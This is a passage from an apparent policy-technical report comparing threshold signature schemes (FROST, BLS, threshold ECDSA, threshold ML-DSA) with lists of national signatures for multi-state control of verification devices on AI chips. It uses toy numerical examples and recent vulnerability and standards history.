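Researchers are still working out how much such a guarantee should cover. *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (2026), which treats FROST as the benchmark for threshold Schnorr signatures, describes a series of increasingly strong definitions. The weakest only rules out forgeries of messages for which no honest signer has issued a partial signature. Under a 3-of-5 rule, that leaves open whether one dishonest state could complete a command that only one honest state had approved. The next definition rules this out. Any scheme that meets the weakest definition also meets this one, but with a security margin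 that shrinks by a factor of at most the number of ways to choose k − 1 keyholders from n. For 3-of-5 that factor is 10, which hardly matters for keys of this size.

A faster variant of FROST no longer guarantees that the states that committed in the first round are the ones that produced the signature. Connolly and colleagues advise against it. A treaty with a handful of signers would save almost no time by using it and would weaken its record of who had consented.

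### Never the same nonce twice

A state that uses the same nonce twice can reveal its share. Suppose State 1, using the simple method, signs another command with its old nonce of 3, and this time the challenge is 5. It sends 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, which is 4 modulo 17. State 3 subtracts the earlier answer, 14, and gets −10, which is 7 modulo 17. The nonce cancels out, leaving State 1's weighted share. Dividing by the public coefficient 10 gives the share, 16. Under a 2-of-3 rule, State 3 now has two shares and can compute the whole key, and nothing in the exchange would alert the others. FROST's second nonce adds one more unknown, so State 3 would need three signatures instead of two.

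Single signers often avoid the need for random numbers by calculating the nonce from the key and the message, as standard Ed25519 does. This is unsafe for a group because State 3 could ask for the same command to be signed again and change only its own nonce. State 1 would then use the same nonce with a different challenge, which would let State 3 calculate State 1's key share from the two responses.

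In FROST, each nonce is a hash of 32 fresh random bytes and the state's share. Including the share helps if the random bytes are predictable, but not if the generator produces the same bytes twice. A signing machine may also reuse nonces if technicians restore it from a backup made between the two rounds, so backups must include the share but never the nonces.

### Garbage and silence

Suppose State 3 sends 6 instead of 5. The total is then 3 and the signature fails. The coordinator can find out which state is responsible because the commitments from key generation let anyone calculate each state's public share, which for State 3 is 8⁹, or 76 modulo 103. The coordinator uses this share, State 3's nonce commitment and the challenge to calculate that 8 raised to State 3's partial signature should equal 14 modulo 103. The correct answer, 5, passes this test because 8⁵ is 14, but 8⁶ is 9. FROST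 therefore lets the coordinator identify the state that made signing fail, a property called identifiable abort. The messages must be authenticated, or State 3 could claim that someone else had sent the 6.

The coordinator can't calculate whether a silent state is refusing, has lost power or is waiting for a minister's approval. Whatever the reason, FROST can't finish the signature without that state, because the coefficients and the challenge depend on exactly which states take part. The coordinator has to start again with a different group, which may also include a state that stalls. Trying every possible group at once would avoid the restarts, but a 7-of-13 rule has 1,716 of them.

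*ROAST*, by Ruffing, Jin and Nick, describes a wrapper around FROST that needs far fewer attempts. The coordinator keeps a list of free signers. Whenever the list has k names, the coordinator removes them and starts a signing session with those signers. A signer returns to the list only after answering correctly, so a disruptive signer can hold up only one session. If at least k of the n signers are honest and willing, at most n − k can be disruptive, so a session with no disruptive signer starts after at most n − k failures. *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures* (2023) gives the same limit, n − k + 1 sessions in total, which is seven for a 7-of-13 rule and three for a 3-of-5 rule.

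Ruffing and colleagues' motivating example for ROAST was Liquid, a payment network whose joint wallet requires 11 of 15 operators to sign. In their tests with 100 signers on different continents and a threshold of 67, the honest signers finished within a few seconds even though the other 33 tried to stop them. Unlike key generation, ROAST needs no deadlines, which suits governments. It can't produce a signature if fewer than k states want one.

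A state may gain by going silent at the last moment. If State 1 has already sent its partial signature, 14, over an open channel, State 3 can compute its own, 5, a year later and add the two to get a valid command, even if State 1 has since changed its mind. State 1 can't withdraw its consent once its partial signature is out, so each command should contain an expiry date or a version number that the device checks.

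### When the device expects another kind of signature

States can choose Schnorr signatures if they design a device from scratch, but if they adopt existing hardware, they may have to produce whatever kind of signature it already accepts.

BLS (Boneh–Lynn–Shacham) signatures are even simpler to split because they have no nonce. The signer turns the message into an element of the group and raises it to the power of the private key. Suppose the message becomes 9 modulo 103 and the private key is 11. State 1 has the share 16 and computes 9¹⁶, which is 23. State 3 has the share 9 and computes 9⁹, which is 100. Anyone can then combine these results by computing 23¹⁰ × 100⁸, which gives 66, the same signature as 9¹¹. Any other quorum would produce the same signature. The states need only one round, don't need to know in advance who else will take part, and can't endanger their shares by repeating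 a nonce.

A drawback of BLS is that the device has to compute a pairing, a relatively slow calculation on special elliptic curves. BLS is also not among the NIST-specified signature systems in the threshold call by Brandão and Peralta, which could be an obstacle for governments that allow only approved cryptography.

An RSA private key is easy to split if everyone takes part in signing. In the earlier example, the public key was (33, 3), the private key 7 and the hash 4. One state could hold 3 and another 4, which add up to 7. The first state computes 4³, which is 31 modulo 33, and the second computes 4⁴, which is 25. Multiplying these results modulo 33 gives 16, the correct signature.

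A k-of-n rule is harder because the Lagrange coefficients contain fractions such as 3/2. Turning these into whole numbers, as the states did modulo 17, requires knowing the modulus for the exponents, and in RSA that number would reveal the private key. Victor Shoup solved this in 2000 by multiplying all the coefficients by a number that clears the fractions. With three keyholders, multiplying by 6 turns 3/2 and −1/2 into 9 and −3. The partial signatures then combine into a power of the true signature, and anyone can use the public key to recover the signature from it. Each partial signature comes with a proof that it is correct, and signing takes only one round. Shoup's scheme relies on a dealer, though. Removing the dealer is laborious because the states would have to find two large primes together without any of them learning either one.

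ECDSA, the elliptic-curve version of the American standard DSS, is much harder to split. Its formula is roughly

z = (h + x·s) / r

where h is the hash of the message and x is a public number derived from the nonce. The division by r causes the trouble, because both the nonce and the key are secret and shared. Multiplying one shared secret by another produces terms that combine a number known only to State 1 with a number known only to State 3. To compute such a term without revealing either number, the states can use an encryption system that allows arithmetic on encrypted data. Each must also prove that it encrypted a number of the right form, using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the other side without disclosing the number.

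ECDSA is just as vulnerable to nonce errors. *Deterministic ECDSA on secp256k1* (2026) notes that it leaks the key if a nonce is repeated, biased or partly known. If only one bit of each nonce leaks, an attacker would need between 2⁴⁰ and 2⁴⁷ signatures. Even 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion, far more than any command key will ever produce, but an attacker needs far fewer if more bits leak.

| System | Rounds to sign | Creating the key without a dealer |
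|---|---|---|
| Schnorr, with FROST | Two; the first can take place before the command exists | Straightforward |
| BLS | One | Straightforward |
| RSA, with Shoup's method | One | Difficult |
| ECDSA | Usually several; some can take place in advance | Straightforward for the key, but the encrypted arithmetic needs its own setup |

A large quantum computer would break all four, and the signature systems designed to resist one are generally harder to split.

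### The broken wallets of 2023

Cryptocurrency companies adopted threshold ECDSA early because Bitcoin and many other currencies use ECDSA signatures. In August 2023, two security companies reported serious flaws in threshold ECDSA software.

Verichains called its findings TSSHOCK. They affected tss-lib, a popular open-source library from BNB Chain, and the modified copies of it that Multichain, THORChain, Threshold Network and Swingby used. Libraries from Axelar, ING Bank, Taurus and ZenGo were also vulnerable. In most of them, a single malicious participant could recover the entire private key after one or two signatures, and the signing would appear normal. Under a 3-of-5 rule, one state could have taken sole control. Verichains demonstrated the attacks on private test networks. THORChain, whose vaults then held about $180 million, halted its live network in March 2023 after receiving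 a working demonstration.

By the time of publication, BNB Chain, Multichain, Taurus, THORChain and Threshold Network had fixed their code. The Axelar and ING Bank libraries were still vulnerable, although Axelar replied that its network didn't use threshold ECDSA. ZenGo had stopped maintaining its library and didn't plan to fix it.

Fireblocks found a separate group of flaws, BitForge, in software used by more than fifteen wallet providers, blockchains and open-source projects. Attackers could extract the full key from implementations of two protocols, GG18 and GG20, after as few as 16 signatures in some cases and as many as a billion in others. A flaw in implementations of a third protocol, Lindell17, exposed the key after about 200 signing requests. Coinbase and Zengo fixed their products promptly, and Zengo said that no customer had lost money. Fireblocks had a commercial interest in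 publicizing the flaws because it sells a competing product that it says is unaffected, but the findings were also presented to specialists at a workshop held by NIST (2023). The workshop abstract lists four attacks, the fastest of which needed one signature. A command key might sign only a few times a year, which would make the slow attacks impractical, but not the fast ones.

These protocols had published security proofs, and most of the libraries had passed audits. But a proof covers a protocol's mathematical description, and several of the failures arose when programmers turned that description into code. The Lindell17 implementations departed from the paper in how they handled failed signatures. Multichain had cut the repetitions of one check from 128 to 1 to save time. Several libraries converted lists of numbers into bytes in an ambiguous way, a detail that papers usually leave to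 the programmer. An auditor had reported this problem in tss-lib in 2019 but rated it minor, and the later fix was incomplete.

Fireblocks found that the published pseudocode for GG18 and GG20 lacked a necessary zero-knowledge proof, so even a programmer who followed it exactly would have written vulnerable software. According to Fireblocks, the error came from changes made in 2020 to repair an earlier weakness.

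NIST's current effort requires both proofs and code. According to *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call* (Brandao, 2025), the proof must show that the key stays secret and signatures stay unforgeable when some participants cheat. The proof may assume that components such as reliable broadcast work, but it must list these assumptions, and the submitted code must include the components. Someone still has to check whether the code matches the proof, but these requirements make that easier.

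For a new device, this history is a strong reason to choose Schnorr or BLS signatures over ECDSA. FROST needs neither encrypted arithmetic nor zero-knowledge proofs during signing, so there is much less to get wrong. Each state could also write its own FROST software and test it against the worked examples in the specification. An error in one state's program would then normally expose only that state's share.

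Repairing the software does not make an old key safe, because a thief might already have copied it without leaving a trace. Verichains therefore advised users to generate new keys and move their money. States would have to install a new root public key on every device in the field, which is far more work than moving money to a new wallet.

### A signing session between capitals

Suppose a treaty has five members and a 3-of-5 rule, and its secretariat wants to fix a security hole in the devices. Each government keeps its share of the signing key on a machine that has never been connected to a network. Data enters and leaves on paper, on a disk or as a pattern that a camera can read.

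The secretariat could send every government the new firmware for inspection weeks before the states sign. Instead of signing the firmware file itself, the states can sign a short command that contains the device type, version number, expiry date and a hash of the firmware. Each government computes the hash from the copy it has inspected and compares it with the one in the command. Connolly and colleagues recommend such checks so that signers don't simply sign whatever they receive. The checks are reliable only if the machine displays the command accurately.

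The messages are short enough for an official to read over the telephone. With Ed25519, a state's two nonce commitments total 64 bytes, or 128 hexadecimal characters, and its partial signature is half as long. The messages don't need to be secret during signing, but the recipient must be sure who sent them, so a government could email its partial signature and confirm it through its embassy.

If the states insist on couriers, a full session takes four journeys. The request goes out, the commitments come back, the command and the list of commitments go out, and the partial signatures come back. At two days per journey, this takes at least eight days. The first round doesn't depend on the command, so each state could deposit, say, twenty numbered commitments in advance and reduce the wait to four days. Each state's machine would have to keep twenty pairs of unused nonces safe, perhaps for months,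 because anyone who learned one pair could calculate the state's share from the partial signature made with it. A state that doesn't want to store nonces could send a delegation with its machine to a joint meeting, where both rounds would take minutes.

A refusal partway through delays signing more when messages travel by courier than when they travel online. If one of the three chosen states doesn't answer, the secretariat has to send a new list to a new group. Under a 3-of-5 rule, two states could each spoil one attempt before the remaining three finish. If the secretariat stores commitments in advance and forms groups as ROAST does, it can start a new session as soon as three states are free, while the old one stays open.

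The states also have to agree in advance on the exact format of a command, including the order and length of each field. If the format ran the numbers together, device type 1 with version 12 and device type 11 with version 2 would both become 112, and one signature would authorise both.

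## Should the device check one joint signature or count separate national ones?

### Counting signatures

A device can enforce a k-of-n rule without any threshold cryptography. Each state signs the command with a key of its own, and the device counts the signatures. Petrie and Aarne propose this for flexHEGs and set out the check in a short piece of pseudocode. The device holds the number k and a list of authorised signers with their public keys. An update arrives with a batch of signatures, each labelled with a signer's name, and the device takes these steps:

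1. It computes the hash of the firmware.
2. It takes the first signature, and skips it if the name isn't on the list or if it has already counted that signer.
3. It checks the signature against the hash and the signer's public key, and counts the signer if the signature is valid.
4. It accepts the update as soon as it has counted k signers. Until then it moves on to the next signature, and if none are left it rejects the update.

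Suppose the rule is 3-of-5, and an update arrives with two signatures from State 1, one from State 2, one from a company that isn't on the list, and a garbled one from State 4. The device counts only States 1 and 2, so it rejects the update.

The pseudocode takes k and the list of signers as inputs, but a real device must read both from protected memory. Otherwise an attacker could supply a list of its own keys in the update package. The duplicate check compares names, not keys, so a state that got one key onto the list under two names would count twice. The signatures should also cover the short command described earlier, not just the firmware. These problems are easy to fix, and an engineer from any of the states could read the whole check in a few minutes.

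With a threshold signature, the device checks one joint signature and does no counting.

### The case for a list

A list of separate national keys needs no joint key ceremony. Each state generates a key pair in its own building with its own equipment and hands over the public key. Distributed key generation, by contrast, requires private channels, a reliable broadcast and rules for handling complaints.

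Signing is also simpler with a list of separate signatures because, unlike FROST, it needs no second round and no fixed group of signers. Each state signs when it is ready, and a state that doesn't respond causes no delay as long as k others sign. If each courier journey takes two days, sending out the command and returning the signatures takes four days, compared with eight for FROST without stored commitments.

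Separate national signatures also avoid a security risk exposed by the broken wallets of 2023. In several of those systems, one participant could extract the whole key, because threshold signing requires each party to use its secret in calculations on numbers the others supply. State 1 makes an ordinary signature alone, so there is no joint signing protocol through which a software bug could leak its key to State 3.

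With separate signatures, states can also choose their own algorithms and hardware. China and Russia have national signature standards, and a government may refuse to protect anything important with a foreign one. The device then needs code for every algorithm the states choose, and more code means more room for bugs. But an attacker who breaks State 2's algorithm and forges its signature still needs k − 1 others to issue a command, while breaking a joint key's algorithm is enough to forge any command.

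### Who signed?

Unlike an ordinary threshold signature, a list also shows who agreed to a command. In the running example, States 1 and 3 signed with partial signatures of 14 and 5, which add up to 2 modulo 17. If State 2 had taken State 3's place with the same nonce, the partial signatures would have been 12 and 7, which also add up to 2 modulo 17, so the device would have received the same signature.

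The choice matters most when something has gone wrong. If a malicious command carries three national signatures, investigators know which three keys to examine, and the other states know whom to remove. A joint signature does not identify the signers, so all five governments can deny involvement, and nobody can tell whose shares a thief might have copied. A secretariat that coordinates the signing can keep records, but three states could meet in private and sign a command without leaving any, and the device would still accept it.

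Petrie and Aarne point out that anyone can show a signature to prove that a state signed an update, but proving that the state did not sign some other update would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains its private key. A state accused of secretly approving a second version of the firmware could not clear itself with the list of national signatures alone.

Some governments may prefer not to leave evidence of how they voted. A small state might vote to restrict a powerful neighbour's chips if nobody could prove that it had, and a large one might want to act against an ally without a public quarrel. A joint signature could let both decide on the merits, because it doesn't show which states signed. But every signer in FROST receives the list of participants, so any of them could reveal who signed. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the state that didn't sign also knows that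 the other four did.

Accountable threshold signatures offer a compromise. In a design that Dan Boneh and Chelsea Komlo published in 2022, the public sees only that a quorum has signed, but the holder of a tracing key can identify the signers. In one construction, the states sign separately and a combiner encrypts the signatures so that only the tracer can read them. The combiner adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted package contains k valid signatures from authorised signers. A treaty's dispute panel could hold the tracing key, or the states could split it among themselves. The drawback is that the device must check a zero-knowledge proof, which takes more code than checking either a list of signatures or a single one.

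For a command key, the better default seems to be showing openly which states approved each command. The states are exercising power over one another's equipment, and a government that wouldn't want its approval known has a reason to hesitate before giving it.

### The case for a joint key

A joint key works with existing hardware. A chip that checks its manufacturer's signature before loading firmware usually verifies one signature with one key. If the states generate a joint key for the same signature system, the factory only has to install a different public key.

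Size matters less, because an Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes, so a 3-of-5 list adds 192 bytes to a firmware file that may run to megabytes. The public keys needn't take much storage either, because the device can keep a 32-byte hash of the key list and receive the list itself with each update.

The strongest argument for a joint key is that states will join and leave a treaty that lasts for decades. The keyholders can pass a joint key to a new group by resharing it, and the devices don't need to change because the public key stays the same. A list of national keys has to be changed in every device. The flexHEG proposal allows this, because an update can replace the list of signers for later updates. But a chip in a warehouse, or one whose owner declines the update, still has the old list and would still count the signature of a state that has left. Petrie and Aarne's licences would help, because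 each licence specifies a minimum firmware version, and a chip with older firmware stops working until its owner updates it. This doesn't work for a device that only reports, although its reports can show which list it holds.

Resharing is convenient but also risky, because any k keyholders could pass the key to a new group without the devices or the other states noticing. With a list of national keys, the same k states would have to publish a signed update naming the new members.

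### Putting one inside the other

The choice can differ between the international and national levels. A state can list a single public key internationally and split the private key at home, for instance among its foreign ministry, defence ministry and nuclear regulator under a 2-of-3 rule. The device then receives one ordinary signature per state. A thief who steals one ministry's share can't sign with it alone, and the government can change which ministries hold shares without asking the other members. Threshold cryptography is also easiest to run between offices that answer to the same government and can meet at short notice.

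The reverse arrangement uses a joint key to sign the current list of national keys. The factory installs only the joint public key in the device. To change members, the states use their shares of the joint key to sign a new list and send it with the next command. The device checks the joint signature on the list before it counts the national signatures on the command. The national signatures record who approved each everyday command, and the states need the slower joint procedure only when the membership changes. The lists must be numbered and have the same rollback protection as firmware, or an attacker could present an old one. Whoever can sign a new list can appoint the signers, so the joint key remains as powerful as any other root key.

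### Signatures that resist quantum computers

All of this assumes that nobody can forge the signatures. A large quantum computer would break every signature scheme whose key states can now easily split. It could also forge a list of separate Ed25519 signatures, since the attacker could work out each private key in turn.

However, a list can switch to other algorithms immediately. NIST published two signature standards for this purpose in August 2024. FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* reports that ML-DSA is the primary one and SLH-DSA is a backup that uses different mathematics. ML-DSA relies on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions, while SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Each state could generate an ML-DSA key today, and the counting procedure would stay the same.

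The signatures are much longer. An ML-DSA signature at the middle security level takes 3.3 kilobytes, so three of them add about 10 kilobytes to an update, which is trivial for a download. But an official can't read a 6,600-character signature over the telephone, so states that keep their signing machines offline would have to transfer signatures using disks or camera-readable patterns.

### Why ML-DSA is hard to split

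ML-DSA resembles a Schnorr signature. As slides by del Pino, Celi and colleagues (2026), in *Mithril*, set out, a random nonce r again hides the private key s in the answer to a challenge c:

z = r + c·s

In ML-DSA, though, r, s and z are long rows of whole numbers, which must be small because the device rejects any signature containing large ones. Without that limit, a forger could find a matching z with school algebra.

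In the Schnorr example the nonce could be anything from 0 to 16 and hid the key perfectly, but a small nonce can leak information about the key. Suppose the private number s and the challenge c can each be −1, 0 or 1, and the nonce r can be anything from −10 to 10. If the answer z is 11, then r must have been 10 and c·s must have been 1, so anyone who knows the challenge can work out s. The signer therefore publishes only answers from −9 to 9, each of which is equally likely whatever the private number is. If the answer is outside that range, the signer discards it and tries again with a new nonce. In this example about one attempt in ten fails. A real signature contains more than a thousand such numbers, and all of them must be in range, so a signer typically needs several attempts.

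This step, called rejection sampling, is easy for one signer but awkward when several share the key. If States 1 and 3 each hold part of the key and part of the nonce, they need the total to decide whether to discard the answer. To learn the total they would have to reveal their parts, and if the answer then had to be discarded, they would already have disclosed something that should have stayed secret. Shamir's method adds to the difficulty because its shares and Lagrange coefficients can be as large as the modulus, while the values here have to stay small.

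*Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, by Celi, del Pino and colleagues, gets around this with a scheme called Mithril. The scheme writes the private key as a sum of short pieces and gives each piece to several keyholders. For a 2-of-3 rule there are three pieces, A, B and C. State 1 gets A and B, State 2 gets B and C, and State 3 gets A and C. Any two states together hold all three pieces, but each state alone lacks one. This is the padlock arrangement from Shamir's puzzle, with pieces of a key in place of locks, and the number of pieces grows just as fast, reaching 20 for a 4-of-6 rule.

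To sign, the states in the quorum divide the pieces so that they use each one exactly once and no state adds up more than necessary. Each state then applies a rejection test to its part of the answer and withholds that part if it fails. Parts that pass are safe to reveal. The states add these up and check that the total is small enough for an ordinary ML-DSA device to accept. Every state must pass in the same attempt, which makes failure more likely, so the protocol runs several attempts in parallel. Celi and colleagues also replaced ML-DSA's test with one that fails less often when several parties must all pass.

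The result is a standard signature that an unmodified device can check. The scheme lets the keyholders generate the key without a dealer, and it remains secure as long as fewer than k of them are corrupt. The proof uses the weakest definition of forgery described earlier, but with at most six keyholders, security under the next definition also follows, with a loss of at most a factor of 20.

A rival design by Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, in *Quorus*, uses general multi-party computation, a set of techniques with which parties can run almost any calculation on secret inputs. It suits larger groups but assumes an honest majority. An earlier scheme, Trilithium, works for two parties and requires a third whom both trust. Celi and colleagues compare the costs for the smallest version of ML-DSA:

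| Scheme | Keyholders | Message rounds (in advance + signing) | Data per keyholder while signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mithril | Up to 6 | 2 + 4 | 0.02 to 1.05 MB |
| Quorus, fewer rounds | No fixed limit | 37 + 23 | 1.5 MB |
| Quorus, less data | No fixed limit | 136 + 79 | 0.7 MB |
| Trilithium | 2 | 1 + 60 | 0.4 MB |

A Mithril attempt takes less than a second between computers on different continents. By courier, four rounds through a coordinator would take eight journeys, or sixteen days at two days each, and a single keyholder may have to send a megabyte. Quorus would not be feasible by courier. States that wanted a joint ML-DSA key would probably have to connect their signing machines or bring them to one place.

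Other designs are appearing quickly. Kao (2026), in *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG*, goes back to Shamir's polynomials for both the key and the nonce and allows any threshold. None of these schemes has had nearly as many years of scrutiny as threshold ECDSA, and even threshold ECDSA software turned out to leak whole keys.

### Why hash-based signatures are harder still

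The simplest hash-based signature scheme signs a single yes-or-no answer. A state picks two secret numbers, one for yes and one for no, and publishes the hash of each. To sign "yes", it reveals the first number. The device hashes that number and checks that the result matches the published hash. Practical systems combine thousands of such secrets so that one short public key can cover many long messages.

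Every threshold method in the earlier sections relies on arithmetic that still works when a secret is split, as when the states multiplied their public parts to get the joint public key. A good hash function is designed to lack this structure, so the hash of a sum has no useful relation to the hashes of its parts. To hash a shared secret, the states would have to run the whole hash function as a multi-party computation, and one SLH-DSA signature takes from about a hundred thousand to a few million hash calculations.

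Older hash-based systems, LMS and XMSS, allow a shortcut. The signer uses up a fixed stock of one-time keys, and signing mostly means revealing secrets that already exist, so a dealer could prepare and split them all in advance. But then the states have to trust a dealer again, and using the same one-time key for two commands could let an outsider forge a third. *Pebble*, a post by the threshold software company Silence Laboratories, concludes that ML-DSA is the only one of NIST's quantum-safe signature standards that groups can yet split efficiently enough to deploy, and names Mithril in particular.

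A list of separate national signatures avoids the difficulty because each state makes its own SLH-DSA signature in the ordinary way. The shortest type of SLH-DSA signature is just under 8 kilobytes, and its public key is 32 bytes.

### What NIST is collecting

The threshold call by Brandão and Peralta, which NIST published in final form in January 2026, should eventually make the choice easier. In the first round, 23 teams submitted 26 previews, which are short plans for later submissions. NIST (2026) lists ten more previews from a second round in July and 24 from a third, whose talks ended on 13 October. Several concern signatures that existing quantum-resistant verification software would accept. Besides Mithril and Quorus, these include TALUS (another threshold ML-DSA scheme), a threshold version of Falcon (a lattice signature on its way to becoming a standard), and Haystack (for hash-based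 signatures).

NIST's Threshold Call won't produce a standard soon. Brandão (2026), in *MPTS 2026 and the NIST Threshold Call*, stresses that it is not a competition to select one. NIST will study the submissions before it makes any recommendations, and Brandão expected a report in about 2027. Complete packages were due on 19 October 2026, but NIST now intends to set the deadlines after the third round. The Mithril and TALUS teams have also declared patents or pending patents that may cover their schemes. Rival governments would want to settle those patent questions before building a treaty on either scheme.

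In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a third-round lattice signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. A team nevertheless submitted a threshold version of HAWK that autumn. Splitting a key protects it from dishonest keyholders but doesn't fix weaknesses in the signature scheme itself.

### Two warnings in one week

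On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results from an unreleased Claude model. The main result is a quantum algorithm for the kind of problem that ML-DSA's security depends on. Its running time grows much more slowly with problem size than that of earlier attacks.

At the sizes in use, the new algorithm does not help an attacker. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, estimates that using it against even the smallest version of ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the best older attacks need. The algorithm's advantage appears as the individual blocks of the lattice grow, but ML-DSA keeps its block size fixed and adds more blocks for higher security. Still, the group thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon. Anthropic,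 in a statement quoted in News' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026), still ranks ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic patterns make ML-DSA efficient.

This recent doubt extends to Mithril and the other threshold ML-DSA schemes, which rely on lattices. Hash-based signatures are also quantum-resistant and don't use lattices, so the doubt doesn't affect them, but states can't yet split their signing keys in practice.

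The second warning concerned cryptography now in use, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) separates it from the lattice papers. On 2 December, American agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some deployed systems. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat and named no algorithms. The next day, the technology chief of Britain's cyber security agency confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use (Smout, *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*). The head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, gave a broader warning, advising people to assume that "anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography" is affected (Gongora, *Digital security*). According to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (thezvi), Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would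 move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve.

NIST responded on the same day. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that the agency reviewed Anthropic's research, reaffirmed its confidence in its post-quantum standards, and promised to retire the older algorithms sooner, but gave no dates.

Outsiders don't know whether the undisclosed discoveries would help an attacker who has only ordinary computers. This uncertainty is tolerable for a web browser, which its maker can update in days, but serious for a device with a fixed root public key, because an attacker can copy that key now and spend years trying to derive the private key. If RSA and elliptic curves are both in doubt, so is every mature threshold signature scheme. FROST is still the easiest of these to use safely, but a device meant to last for decades shouldn't depend on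 it alone.

Procurement rules also favor quantum-resistant algorithms. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, new purchases for American national security systems must use them from 1 January 2027. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives the end of 2031 as the deadline for quantum-resistant signatures on the most important civilian federal systems. Treaty equipment may fall outside both rules, but a government would find it hard to justify a weaker standard for a device that commands its AI industry.

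### Two unrelated algorithms

CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that their owners can quickly replace any one scheme. For a verification device, each state could sign every command twice, once with ML-DSA and once with SLH-DSA, and the device would count the state's approval only if both signatures were valid. A forger would have to break both algorithms. With the middle version of ML-DSA and the shortest SLH-DSA signatures, three states' signatures would add about 34 kilobytes to an update.

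The device must require both signatures. If it accepted either, a forger would need to break only the weaker algorithm. Requiring both doesn't lock out the rightful keyholders when one algorithm is broken, because they can still sign with it. They can then send out an update that replaces it while the other algorithm prevents forgery.

Letting each state choose one signature algorithm protects against a break in any single algorithm only if fewer than k states use the same one. Under a 3-of-5 rule, if three states chose ML-DSA and two chose SLH-DSA, anyone who broke ML-DSA could forge a quorum of signatures. The states would have to check this condition again whenever a member joined or changed its key.

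The part of the device that cannot be updated needs the most conservative signature algorithm. Many chips contain a small permanent program that checks the first piece of firmware at every start. If the program's only algorithm fails, the owner has to replace the chip. A hash-based signature suits this program because checking it requires little more than a hash function, which the device must have anyway. Algorithms in the updatable firmware can change as research advances. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (NIST, 2025) describes this kind of hardware and firmware replacement as something to plan for in advance, along with ways to keep the system running during the change.

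States that still want a joint key could combine the two methods by having the device require both a FROST signature and k separate SLH-DSA signatures. If elliptic-curve cryptography were broken, the separate signatures would still enforce the k-of-n rule, but the joint key would no longer add any protection.

Protecting sealed records is more urgent than protecting commands. An attacker can forge a command only after breaking a signature algorithm, and the states may have replaced it by then. But an attacker who breaks an encryption algorithm can also read data collected earlier, and the American warning notes that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. The states can again get joint control from standard parts. For each record, the device picks a fresh random key, encrypts the record with it and splits the key among the states with Shamir's method. It then encrypts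 each state's share in two layers, one using ML-KEM, NIST's lattice-based encryption standard, and the other using an unrelated system. Any k states can decrypt their shares and combine them to open that record, and pooling the shares exposes nothing else. The device can act as the dealer without weakening secrecy because it already knows what is in the record.

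## How many states should have to agree, and to which actions?

### Misuse and deadlock

Under a k-of-n rule, any k keyholders can together misuse the key, and any n − k + 1 can form a blocking set, making the key unusable by refusing to sign. With five keyholders, these two numbers add up to six, so each additional state required for misuse reduces the number needed to block by one. Under a 3-of-5 rule, it takes three states to do either. Under a 5-of-5 rule, misuse requires all five states, but each government has a veto that it can use as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

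Suppose each of five keyholders is unavailable 10% of the time, because of a broken machine, a public holiday or a change of government. Suppose also that an attacker has a 5% chance of getting hold of any one keyholder's share. A 4-of-5 rule works when all five are available, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. It also works when exactly one is missing, which adds 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 33%, for a total of 92%. The same method gives the other figures:

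| Rule | Chance that enough keyholders are available | Chance that an attacker gets a quorum | States needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-5 | 59% | 3 in 10 million | 1 |
| 4-of-5 | 92% | 3 in 100,000 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| 2-of-5 | 99.95% | 2 in 100 | 4 |

The inputs are invented, but other small probabilities give a similar pattern. Lowering the threshold from 5-of-5 to 4-of-5 makes the key usable far more often, and an attack remains very unlikely even though it becomes about a hundred times more likely. Lowering it again to 3-of-5 adds only another seven percentage points of availability and makes an attack almost forty times more likely than under 4-of-5. On these numbers, 4-of-5 looks better for actions that can wait a week, and 3-of-5 looks better for more urgent ones.

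Adding keyholders can improve both availability and resistance to attack. A 5-of-9 rule works 99.9% of the time, and an attacker gets a quorum in about 3 cases in 100,000, so it is as hard to attack as 4-of-5 and available more often than 3-of-5. However, couriers must reach more capitals, and the gain depends on the added keyholders being as careful as the others and on keyholders failing independently.

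### An election nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of cryptographers, discovered the drawback of requiring unanimity in its 2025 election for three directors and four officers. IACR (2025) announced that it would use Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the votes, and named the three members of its election committee. These members were also the decryption trustees, each holding a private key, and Helios could decrypt the tally only if all three contributed.

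The association had chosen this rule so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or decide the outcome. heise online's *WTF* remarks that professional cryptographers evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

Voting ran from 17 October to 16 November (Turner, 2025, *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*). Two trustees then uploaded their contributions, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his key through what the association called an honest human mistake. Without it, nobody could read the result, although the encrypted votes were intact and the other two keys worked. The association declared the election void and scheduled another for 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and electoral roll. Yung resigned as trustee, and Michel Abdalla, the association's president, replaced him.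 For the rerun, the association adopted a 2-of-3 rule and written procedures for looking after the keys.

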